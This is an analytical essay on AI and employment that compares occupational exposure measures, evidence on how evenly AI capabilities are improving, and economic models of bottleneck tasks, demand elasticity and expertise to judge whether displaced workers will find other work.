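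Both measures put office work near the top. Billing clerks, file clerks and bookkeepers have an OECD gap of about zero. The two rankings disagree about many other occupations. Dishwashers have very low Copilot scores and no coverage in Anthropic's data, but the OECD ranks food preparation among the groups closest to AI's abilities. University teachers rank high in the Copilot and Anthropic data but far from AI's abilities in the OECD's ranking.

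Two differences in method probably explain the conflict. The OECD counts vision and robotics, which matter in kitchens and factories and which text-based chatbots lack. It also compares AI with everything the job demands. A lawyer may be able to give AI much of the drafting, but the job also needs more judgement and accountability than AI had in the OECD's ratings, so law has a gap of 5.8. Task-based scores measure how much of a job AI could help with, while the OECD's gaps are closer to measuring whether AI could do the job without the worker.

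Hands-on care and construction appear well protected across the measures. Roofers, cement masons and massage therapists all have Copilot scores of 0.01. In the OECD's ranking, community and social service work has the widest gap of any group, at 6.4, and firefighters and psychiatrists are also among the best protected. Some other professions may not stay protected for long. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level on the OECD's scale, exposure would extend to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. Programming may already be exposed, since Anthropic's researchers found Claude in use across three-quarters of it.

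Whether high-paid or low-paid workers are more exposed also depends on the measure. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 per cent more on average than those with no coverage, and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude that high-wage work is more exposed on most indices. Tomlinson and colleagues found only a weak correlation of 0.13 between their scores and pay. Their high-scoring occupations include telemarketing and customer service as well as management consulting. The OECD ranks clerks and factory workers among the most exposed and surgeons and judges among the least, which if anything suggests that lower-paid work is more exposed.

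The evidence on sex is more consistent. Murugan and colleagues find that women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries where they could compare the two, mainly because more women have office and sales jobs. The exceptions include India and Pakistan, where many women work on farms or in household businesses. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 8.5 per cent of women's jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 3.9 per cent of men's.

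### Robots, routine software and AI

Industrial robots work mostly in factories, and manufacturing provides about 7 per cent of American jobs, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Conventional software spread much further, but into tasks whose rules a programmer could write down. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) contrasts measures from that period, which put lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs most at risk, with recent ones that give higher scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The OECD also found that earlier technologies mainly affected men and low-skilled workers, whereas generative AI reaches more women and high-skilled workers.

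Yet an influential forecast from before generative AI also gave a very high total. In 2017 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and found that 47 per cent of American jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70 per cent. They thought machines would remain limited in perceiving and handling objects in cluttered places, in creativity and in social intelligence, so their forecast put most well-paid work at low risk.

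Generative AI reaches a large part of the work that Frey and Osborne considered safe. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, matches Frey and Osborne's 2017 probabilities to 70 occupations from the top and bottom of Microsoft's ranking. Sixteen of the 70 had a low risk in 2017. Twelve of these, including writers, editors, mathematicians and management analysts, are now among the occupations where Copilot is most useful. The other four are oral surgeons, prosthodontists (dentists who fit crowns and dentures), ship engineers and supervisors of firefighters, who all combine expert knowledge with doing or supervising skilled physical work. Because the 70 occupations come from the extremes of one ranking, these proportions do not apply to the economy as a whole.

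Language models have added to the risks from earlier kinds of automation, not replaced them. Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 90 per cent probability of automation, and better robots could still prove them right, although language models can do little of a roofer's work. The strongest case for AI's unusual breadth therefore counts language models and robots together, as the OECD does, because language models alone do not reach most manual work.

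### How reliable the counts are

Ratings are judgements, and researchers increasingly have AI models make them. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters by having nine models rate how far generative AI could speed up 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups. All nine models had the same instructions and job descriptions, and their ratings were given the same weights, taken from a survey of how important each activity was to workers. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1 per cent with one model's ratings and 38 per cent with another's.

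The models agreed much more on the order of occupations, with a correlation of 0.74 to 0.92 between any two models' rankings. It is therefore fairly safe to say that bookkeepers are more exposed than roofers, but the share of all jobs rated highly exposed depends on which model did the rating. Successive versions from one company disagreed as much as models from different companies did. Averaging all nine models makes the ranking steadier but can't remove a mistake they all share.

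Broady and colleagues checked Frey and Osborne's forecast against changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. Among their 70 occupations, employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in those rated high-risk and 6 per cent in those rated moderate-risk, and rose by 8 per cent in those rated low-risk. Telemarketers declined by 51 per cent and switchboard operators by 47 per cent. The high-risk group's average fell less than the moderate group's because each occupation counts equally and employment of fashion models, a job Frey and Osborne had rated 98 per cent likely to be automated, grew by 131 per cent. Without fashion models, the high-risk group also fell by about 6 per cent.

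The 2017 scores thus separated growing occupations from shrinking ones moderately well, but were poor at predicting what would happen to any one occupation. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period, so the comparison can't show that automation caused the declines. Far fewer than 47 per cent of jobs disappeared, though Frey and Osborne had estimated what machines could do, not when employers would use them. Massenkoff and McCrory describe a similar case. A well-known study found that about a quarter of American jobs could move abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

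The gap between possible and observed use is the other main reason for caution. Some of it comes from limits of the models, and some from laws, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude doing it. The ratings seem to pick out the right tasks, since Eloundou and colleagues had judged 97 per cent of the tasks people brought to Claude feasible. Observed exposure also underestimates AI use to some degree, because it covers only one company's products.

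Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by asking a nationally representative sample of American workers which tasks they used generative AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use it in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half do. Exposure scores explain only some of the differences in adoption. They also warn that measures built from chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. That would make AI's reach look wider than it is, which is a reason to discount Microsoft's finding that most occupations overlap with what people do on Copilot.

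### How much of a job has to be within reach

How far the first premise holds depends on how much of a job AI must be able to do for the job to count as reached. If a tenth of the tasks is enough, AI already reached four in five American workers in 2023. If it has to be half, AI reached about one in five, though the British ratings show how unstable any such count is. The best global estimate, from the ILO, is that 3.3 per cent of jobs consist almost entirely of tasks that AI could do, and most of those jobs are clerical.

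AI's reach is therefore broad in rich countries, but partial for most workers. It extends well beyond that of factory robots and includes professional work that forecasters thought safe less than ten years ago. This supports the premise that AI affects many occupations at once, but not the stronger claim that displaced workers would have nowhere to go, because 30 per cent of American workers are in jobs where Claude is hardly used. However, those jobs pay much less on average than the most exposed ones, and if the OECD is right about kitchens and factories, AI and robots together can do more of the work in some of them than chatbot data suggest.

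## Is AI improving evenly across kinds of work?

The second premise of the argument is that AI's abilities in different occupations rise together. Exposure scores cannot test this, because they do not measure how well AI does a task or how quickly it is improving. If the premise holds, as Amodei expects, a bookkeeper who leaves because software does the accounts will soon find software doing the next office job too. Otherwise, some kinds of work will stay out of AI's reach long enough for people to move into them.

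"Evenly" can refer to AI's level of ability across kinds of work or to its pace of improvement. AI could be much better at some kinds of work than at others while improving at all of them at the same pace.

### The jagged frontier

Differences in AI's level of ability across tasks are usually called the jagged frontier. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the term to a 2023 study co-authored by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. In the study, management consultants worked on realistic assignments with or without GPT-4, and those who had the model did better on most of the work. The researchers also included a problem they had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, though the consultants had no sign that it was different. On that problem, consultants with GPT-4 got the right answer less often than those without it.

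Toner also describes an AI model that ran a small shop for staff at Anthropic. It gave customers a payment address it had made up, so it could not collect their money. It sold metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It told one customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

GPT-4 and the shopkeeper are old models by the standards of late 2026. Mollick now describes Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, as "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can do, or as "jagged AGI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the phrase and reports that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, but Mollick still calls it "jagged".

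### Sixty thousand ratings of office tasks

Mertens and colleagues at the research centre MIT FutureTech ran the broadest test so far of how well AI does tasks from across the economy. They started with 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and had GPT-4 pick those where a language model might cut the time a worker needs by at least 10 per cent. This removed purely physical work and left 11,768 tasks. The results published in July 2026 cover 6,648 of them.

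GPT-5 turned each task into workplace scenarios of about 150 words that contained everything needed for an answer. The researchers used one or two scenarios per task and gave each to five models from a pool of 41, the newest of which came out in August 2025. The models had to answer in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43 per cent of the initial data because raters had failed attention checks or given implausible answers. They ended up with more than 60,000 ratings.

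Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive it. A score of 1 to 3 means someone would have to redo most or all of the work, and 4 to 6 means the answer helps but needs editing. A 7 just meets the requirements and can be used without edits, so Mertens and colleagues count scores of 7 or more as success. An 8 is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better. Almost exactly half of all answers scored at least 8.

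They then asked how success changes with the length of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Their estimate across all the models is a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

Here p is the probability of success and T is the person's time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 however long the task is. For a one-hour task, log₁₀(60) is about 1.78, so the right side is 0.54 and p is 63 per cent. For a ten-hour task, the right side is 0.27 and p is 57 per cent. Making a task ten times longer lowers the predicted success rate by only six or seven percentage points.

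That curve is surprisingly flat. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had earlier found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep, for software and research tasks. On METR's slope, a model that completed 63 per cent of one-hour tasks would complete only 37 per cent of ten-hour ones.

### Rising tide or crashing wave

How steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer determines how much warning workers get. On a steep curve, a model nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones. As models improve, tasks that were just out of reach quickly go from nearly impossible to routine. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. On a flat curve, each new model does somewhat better at tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide.

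The data fit a pattern of broad, fairly even improvement. Leading models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same margin on short and long tasks, and the improvement was similar in most groups of occupations. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 per cent in mid-2024 to more than 70 per cent by autumn 2025.

If that pace continues, by 2030 the best models will complete most of the tasks in the study to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time, and will beat an average worker 78 to 91 per cent of the time. Mertens and colleagues regard these rates as upper bounds because they expect growth in computing power to become too expensive and improvements in algorithms and chips to slow.

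But their data end with models from August 2025, and later evidence weakens that judgement. METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November 2026 and measured improvement on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. If the faster pace extends to ordinary office tasks, the 2030 projection is no longer an upper bound.

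In the MIT study, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate also doubled every 2.7 months. This sounds more dramatic than it is. Success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so even a small rise in success greatly increases the corresponding task length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. They also report that the best models never reached an 80 per cent success rate on tasks longer than about five minutes, so an employer who needed that success rate could not have relied on them for much.

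The researchers call the rising tide double-edged. Gradual improvement is predictable, which gives workers, firms and governments some years to prepare, but it also reaches nearly all text-based work. A worker who moves from a task AI does well to a text-based task it does less well may only be postponing the problem. This makes the finding the best evidence for Amodei's view, at least within office work.

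### How far the levels differ

The success rates vary by occupational group, though by less than the word "jagged" suggests.

| Occupational group | Answers usable without edits | Average time a person would need |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
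| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

Repair work ranks highest because the test covered only its text-based part. A model that drafts a good maintenance plan cannot replace a compressor, so the 69 per cent result is a poor guide to how much of a mechanic's job AI could take over. Lawyers work largely with text, so the 49.8 per cent result applies to much more of their job.

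The method also hides some of the unevenness. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-5 to check that a language model could complete each scenario in text, without outside information. Real tasks often require finding the right file, opening several programs or getting an answer from a colleague, and they acknowledge that their design leaves out such work. So their finding applies to tasks that can be described in half a page and answered in a page or two.

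AI did far worse on whole projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), the centre's own April announcement of the study, reported that AI still failed at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects. A freelancer's client expects a finished product, and one serious mistake can make it unusable. The announcement also listed long-term planning and some kinds of abstract reasoning as continuing weaknesses.

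### Tests on whole pieces of work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. He expected that to change before the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of the experiment, with tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project. The models had to gather context and use tools as Epoch's staff do, and their work was judged by the standards the organisation applies to people. In October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met about 65 per cent of the criteria on average.

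A month later, newer models still fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. These tasks come from one small research organisation, so the scores do not carry over to nursing homes or insurance offices, but its staff do the kind of desk work that exposure indices rank as highly exposed.

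Benchmarks can overstate how close AI is to doing a job. GDPval, which OpenAI built from realistic tasks in 44 occupations, is one of the most careful. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched human experts on it soon after its release, while AI's economic effects remained muted. Hong and colleagues offer several reasons for this gap: designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

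OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", gives figures on the company's own research staff, who hand much of their work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. Both are technical tasks inside one AI company, yet the gap in success rates is almost three times as wide as the gap between legal work and repair in the MIT study.

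In October, agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed during those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The October success rate was 11 percentage points lower for tasks roughly twice as long, while on the MIT curve a tenfold increase in length lowers the rate by only six or seven points. Long engineering tasks seem to behave more like METR's steep curve, which also came from software work, so the rising tide may not describe all office work equally well.

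Competing models have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 reached 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in 11 fields, but call it bad at software engineering. An employer can use one company's model for calculations and another's for code. So the best available model for each task is what matters for workers, and the models' combined abilities are less uneven than any single model's.

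Cost may keep AI's progress somewhat uneven. Kan and colleagues left government and real estate out of their test because they judged many tasks not worth the price of the best models. They expect AI's impact to become more unequal across the economy. If developers concentrate on the fields that pay most, such as chip design, finance and law, AI could be slow to improve at low-paying work that isn't especially hard for it.

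### Hands and bodies

The MIT study and Epoch's tests leave out manual work, but G. van Vugt's 2026 Substack essay, *The final frontiers*, includes it. *When the Escape Routes Close* (Westover, 2026) describes the essay in detail and uses it to argue that displaced workers are running out of other work to move into.

Van Vugt estimates AI's performance on all 87 skills and abilities that O\*NET uses to describe work, from reading comprehension to stamina. Each score is the percentile of human performance that AI had reached at a cost no higher than a worker's wage. A score at the 70th percentile for writing would mean that AI matches or beats 70 per cent of professional writers for the same money or less. By this measure, AI reached the level of the median person on 16 per cent of the skills in 2020 and on 62 per cent in 2025. The average score rose from the 18th to the 56th percentile, a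 little faster after 2023 than before.

Van Vugt's ranking of skills is probably more reliable than totals such as the 62 per cent. Van Vugt based the scores on public benchmarks, which have the weaknesses that Epoch describes, and checked them by having two AI models, Gemini and Claude, make their own assessments under conservative assumptions. The two models may share the same mistake, and Henseke and colleagues found that AI raters agree better on rankings than on totals.

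AI's scores vary widely across abilities. It scored at the 92nd percentile for producing ideas, the 83rd for written expression and the 79th for programming, but only at the 6th for finger dexterity. Its scores for stamina, strength and bodily coordination were similarly low. Westover attributes the dexterity score to the cost of hardware and the difficulty of using robots in unstructured environments where, unlike on an assembly line, objects and people are not in fixed places. The best robots are improving faster than the ones employers can afford. Westover expects hardware to get cheaper as software did, but a robot hand also has to be built, maintained and replaced.

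Counting skills can also make a job look closer to automation than it is. Van Vugt's method rates baristas 88 per cent complete because AI has passed the human level in nearly everything the job requires except preparing the drink, but a café that automated the other tasks would still need a person to do that.

### How long weaknesses last

Amodei's claim that developers close nearly every gap within months is easiest to test on weaknesses that people named in advance. Research-level mathematics gives it the strongest support. Late in 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new and very hard problems, on which the best model scored about 2 per cent. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest of them for several years at least. Little more than a month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25 per cent, according to *We are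 in a new paradigm of AI progress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Less than two years later, in October 2026, OpenAI published new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs that a computer can check.

AI is taking longer to match professional judgement. It failed all of Ho's tasks in February 2026, and by November the best model met about four-fifths of Epoch's criteria. The later tests used more tasks and a finer scale, so the results are not directly comparable, but the change was large for nine months. Even so, no model reached an employee's standard. In interviews, OpenAI staff still criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they examined. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about how to train its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence"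 that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Ordinary errors in office work have declined at a slower, steadier rate. In the MIT data, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that rate, it would fall from 40 per cent in mid-2024 to 20 per cent around the start of 2027 and 10 per cent around 2029. That decline would take years, but it is still fast compared with electricity or the tractor.

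Manual dexterity has lasted longest as a human advantage over machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines struggled with things a small child finds easy, such as recognising a face or tying a shoe, but did comparatively well at chess. Phones now recognise faces, but almost four decades later, handling soft, irregular objects at a competitive price was still near the bottom of van Vugt's ranking.

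AI probably improves faster at work where developers can easily tell success from failure. Training a model on its predecessor's failures, the method Amodei describes, requires a quick and cheap way to recognise a good answer. Software can check a mathematical proof, and developers can test a program by running it. But an experienced person has to read a research plan, which is why Epoch grades by hand. Developers have to test a robot on real objects, which it can break. Some gaps close within months, as Amodei says, but he generalises from the kind his own industry is best placed to fix.

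### Broad progress, unequal levels

The MIT study and the tests on whole pieces of work disagree less than they seem to, because AI can improve at every kind of work without reaching the same standard in each. Suppose legal work and repair paperwork start from their averages in the MIT study, 50 and 69 per cent, and both improve along a logistic curve at the pace of the best models in 2024 and 2025. After about three years they would be at roughly 73 and 86 per cent, and after six at 88 and 94. The gap would shrink from 19 points to 13 and then to 6, because the group that is ahead has less room left to improve.

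Within text-based work, AI's abilities mostly rise together. AI is better at some office tasks than others, but these differences are temporary if the trend continues, and a clerk who retrains for a better-protected desk job would be protected for only a few years. AI has so far lagged further behind people on engineering projects that run for many hours and on work that depends on judgement, though this gap narrowed quickly in 2026. While such gaps last, they can preserve jobs if the tasks left to workers are essential to the employer.

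The premise of even improvement does not hold for work that depends on hands, strength or moving around unfamiliar places. AI is further behind in this work and, as far as anyone has measured, is held back by the price of machines as well as by what software can do. Van Vugt's average of the 56th percentile does not show this gap because it combines skills in which AI outperforms most professionals with others in which it can barely compete.

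## Does uneven capability leave enough work inside existing jobs?

Where AI does part of a job badly, someone still has to do that part. At an Anthropic press briefing in New York on 5 May 2026, Amodei argued that this could leave workers with plenty to do. If AI took over 90 per cent of a job, he said, the remaining tenth "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and workers would become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, contrasts this with Amodei's earlier forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office work within years.

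Economists call the remaining tenth a bottleneck task, because the whole job can go no faster than the person doing that task. Automating the rest makes the worker more productive, but it keeps the worker employed only if customers want the extra output and the worker is good at the remaining task.

### The arithmetic of the last tenth

Suppose a tax return takes an accountant ten hours, nine to enter figures and fill in forms and one to discuss difficult points with the client. If AI takes over the nine hours, the accountant can finish ten returns in the time that one used to take. In general, if AI does a share s of the work, each worker can produce 1/(1 − s) times as much. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Checking AI's work reduces the gain. If the accountant spent an hour reviewing it on each return, every return would take two hours and output would rise only fivefold.

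What happens to the number of accountants depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so that the price falls to a tenth. With a constant elasticity ε, sales grow by a factor of 10^ε. Each return needs a tenth of the labour, so:

employment after ÷ employment before = 10^ε ÷ 10 = 10^(ε − 1)

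The table applies the same rule to other shares of the job. The last three columns show employment as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of the job AI does | Output per worker | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.71 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 times | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 100 times | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |

Employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, and the change is larger when AI does more of the job. Alex Imas, the University of Chicago economist whose argument Amodei was recalling, gives the extreme case in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* If customers buy no more at the lower price, a firm whose workers become ten times as productive lays off nine in ten of them.

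The optimistic case rests on the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist, observed that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption because people found many new uses for cheaper power. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo expects AI to have a similar effect on employment. If legal advice became much cheaper, for instance, many people who now go without a lawyer might hire one.

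Assuming that prices fall in proportion to labour overstates how many jobs would remain, because customers also pay for offices, software and profits. If salaries make up 60 per cent of the price of a tax return, cutting the labour by nine-tenths lowers the price by only 54 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales would then rise 3.2 times while output per accountant rose tenfold, so employment would fall to about a third of its previous level. Keeping every accountant in work would require an elasticity of about 3.

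Demand can also saturate. People may buy more tax advice if its price halves, but few will file a second return. If the elasticity is 1.5 until the price has halved and 0.5 after that, employment first rises by 41 per cent, then falls to 63 per cent of its starting level by the time the price is a tenth of the original. Early growth in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that the growth will last.

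Some employers need only a fixed amount of work. When Jason Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, it had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. This is an experienced manager's judgement, and other economists received an earlier version of it badly. Furman treats what the council could do in future as a separate and more important question. Similarly, Amodei said that companies can do the same with fewer people or do more with the people they have, and that doing more "requires creativity".

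### Why the remaining task can raise pay

The economic theory behind the bottleneck argument is named after the O-ring, a rubber seal that failed in the cold and led to the breakup of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the accident to describe production in which every step has to go well for the result to be worth much. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to the tasks within a job. It multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them, so a report with excellent analysis and unusable figures is worth little.

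In their model a worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. The firm can have machines do k of the tasks at a fixed quality, θ, which leaves the worker more time for the others:

output before = (ah/n)^n

output after = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a job has ten equal tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the ten qualities. If a machine does one task as well as the worker did, the worker can spend a ninth more time on each of the other nine, and output rises to about 2.6 times its old level. Output would rise even if the machine were only 40 per cent as good as the worker at that task. If machines do nine tasks as well as the worker did, the worker can spend ten times as long on the tenth, and output rises tenfold. In that case,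 the machines must be at least 78 per cent as good as the worker for output to rise. Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time to the remaining tasks the focus mechanism. When it raises what an extra hour of the worker's time is worth to the firm, pay usually rises too.

The size of these gains depends on the assumption that spending ten times as long on a task makes the result ten times better. An accountant who spent ten hours instead of one discussing a tax return would probably not give much better advice. If extra time soon stops improving the work, the accountant needs more clients to stay busy, and employment again depends on demand.

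Even so, Gans and Goldfarb give good reason to distrust exposure scores as forecasts of job loss. These scores usually add up tasks as though automating one had no effect on the value of the others. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extend the reasoning to the whole economy. They treat every task as a weak link, meaning that no amount of one task can fully make up for a shortage of another. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms can replace one task with another, at 0.3. When it is below 1, the scarcest task limits output even if every other task is in infinite supply.

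Computing power has grown enormously, but the share of American business income that pays for information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In one of his illustrative calculations, described in Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19 per cent.

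Weak links help labour as a whole, because the tasks that machines cannot do become more valuable, but they may hurt workers in an occupation whose output AI makes cheap. If a whole occupation supplied one of Jones and Tonetti's tasks, a tenfold fall in the task's cost would only about double its use, and employment in the occupation would drop to a fifth. Something similar happened in farming, where people did not eat proportionally more as food became cheaper. A bottleneck protects the people in an automated job only if the bottleneck task is part of that job. If the scarce task belongs to an electrician or a nurse, an accountant gains from it only as a customer or by changing occupation.

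### Who can do what is left

David Autor and Neil Thompson, both at MIT, begin by comparing accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both did mostly routine work before office computers spread, and software then took over that work. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent and their numbers fell by 32 per cent, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent and their numbers rose by 175 per cent.

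Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, attribute the difference to which tasks the machines removed. Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, leaving problems that needed expertise, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. Handheld scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing that had once required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking shelves, which many more people could do. The growth of online retail probably also accounts for part of the increase in inventory clerks.

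Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They rated the expertise each task required by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent and employment tended to fall. When the required expertise fell, wages fell and employment tended to rise.

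The tenth of the accountant's tax return work that remains is the part that takes the most experience. People who can do it may prosper, but a trainee who was useful for filling in forms may not qualify. Autor and Thompson expect the same split in software. AI does routine coding for senior engineers, who can then spend more time on design, but that coding is junior engineers' main expertise. Autor and Thompson predict lower starting pay, though possibly more jobs, as people with weaker technical skills enter the field. In medicine, AI that diagnoses well could lower doctors' pay and let nurses take on more of their work, if licensing rules allow it.

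These are predictions, and the one about junior staff raises a further problem, because people usually gain expertise by doing simpler tasks first. Furman has the same concern about the Council of Economic Advisers, where young economists learned by doing work that AI can now do. Autor and Thompson think apprenticeships or programs like medical residencies could replace the lost experience. Someone would have to pay for this training, and in some existing programs the learners pay for it themselves.

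Workers in the same occupation can also fare differently, depending on what each is good at. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimated these differences for American workers. They sorted the O\*NET tasks into 38 groups and used a language model to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time among them. Workers spend more than half their time on a single group in only 2 per cent of occupations, which supports the view that most jobs are bundles of different tasks.

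Freund and Mann then inferred people's skills from their pay and job choices in a long-running survey. For example, software engineers write code, while economists write both code and prose. If someone has held both jobs, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code and, given that, their pay as an economist indicates how well they write. Freund and Mann combined these estimates with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what language models can do to project how automation would change earnings.

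Office workers who chose their jobs because they were good at processing information lose the most. They leave for their next-best occupation and take a large pay cut. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating other people stay and earn more, because the job now consists mostly of what they do well. People who enter the occupation after automation gain the most, because poor information-processing skills no longer keep them out.

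Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises in these projections, largely because different people now hold the jobs. Many of the original clerks have left, so the higher average does not show that AI helped them. Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate the effect of changing tasks, so their projections leave out the job losses that saturated demand would cause.

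Their result also bears on Amodei's fear that AI will harm people of lower ability in every trade. Using a separate model, *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) finds that automation's effect on inequality depends on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at others. In many of the paper's cases, inequality falls as the technology improves and then rises.

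### Evidence from firms and occupations

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested the bottleneck argument on American firms between 2010 and 2023. They used online CVs to find the employees who built each firm's AI systems and to learn what the systems did, then matched those uses to the tasks of the firm's other staff. For each occupation, they calculated average exposure and how far it was concentrated in a few tasks. Exposure is concentrated when software that files expense claims affects one small task in a job, for example, but not when a customer service chatbot affects nearly everything a call-centre worker does.

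An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's jobs by about 14.5 per cent over five years. A similar increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 per cent, as the bottleneck argument predicts when workers can turn to other tasks. To test whether AI was the cause, the researchers used differences in how many AI graduates came from the universities where each firm usually recruited. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the remaining losses in exposed occupations. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 per cent of their share of employment.

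This is the strongest evidence that leftover tasks support employment, but the gain from concentration was only about half as large as the loss from average exposure. Most of the data also predate generative AI. Language models can help with many of an office worker's tasks at once, so in most offices their effect may be closer to the chatbot's than to the expense software's.

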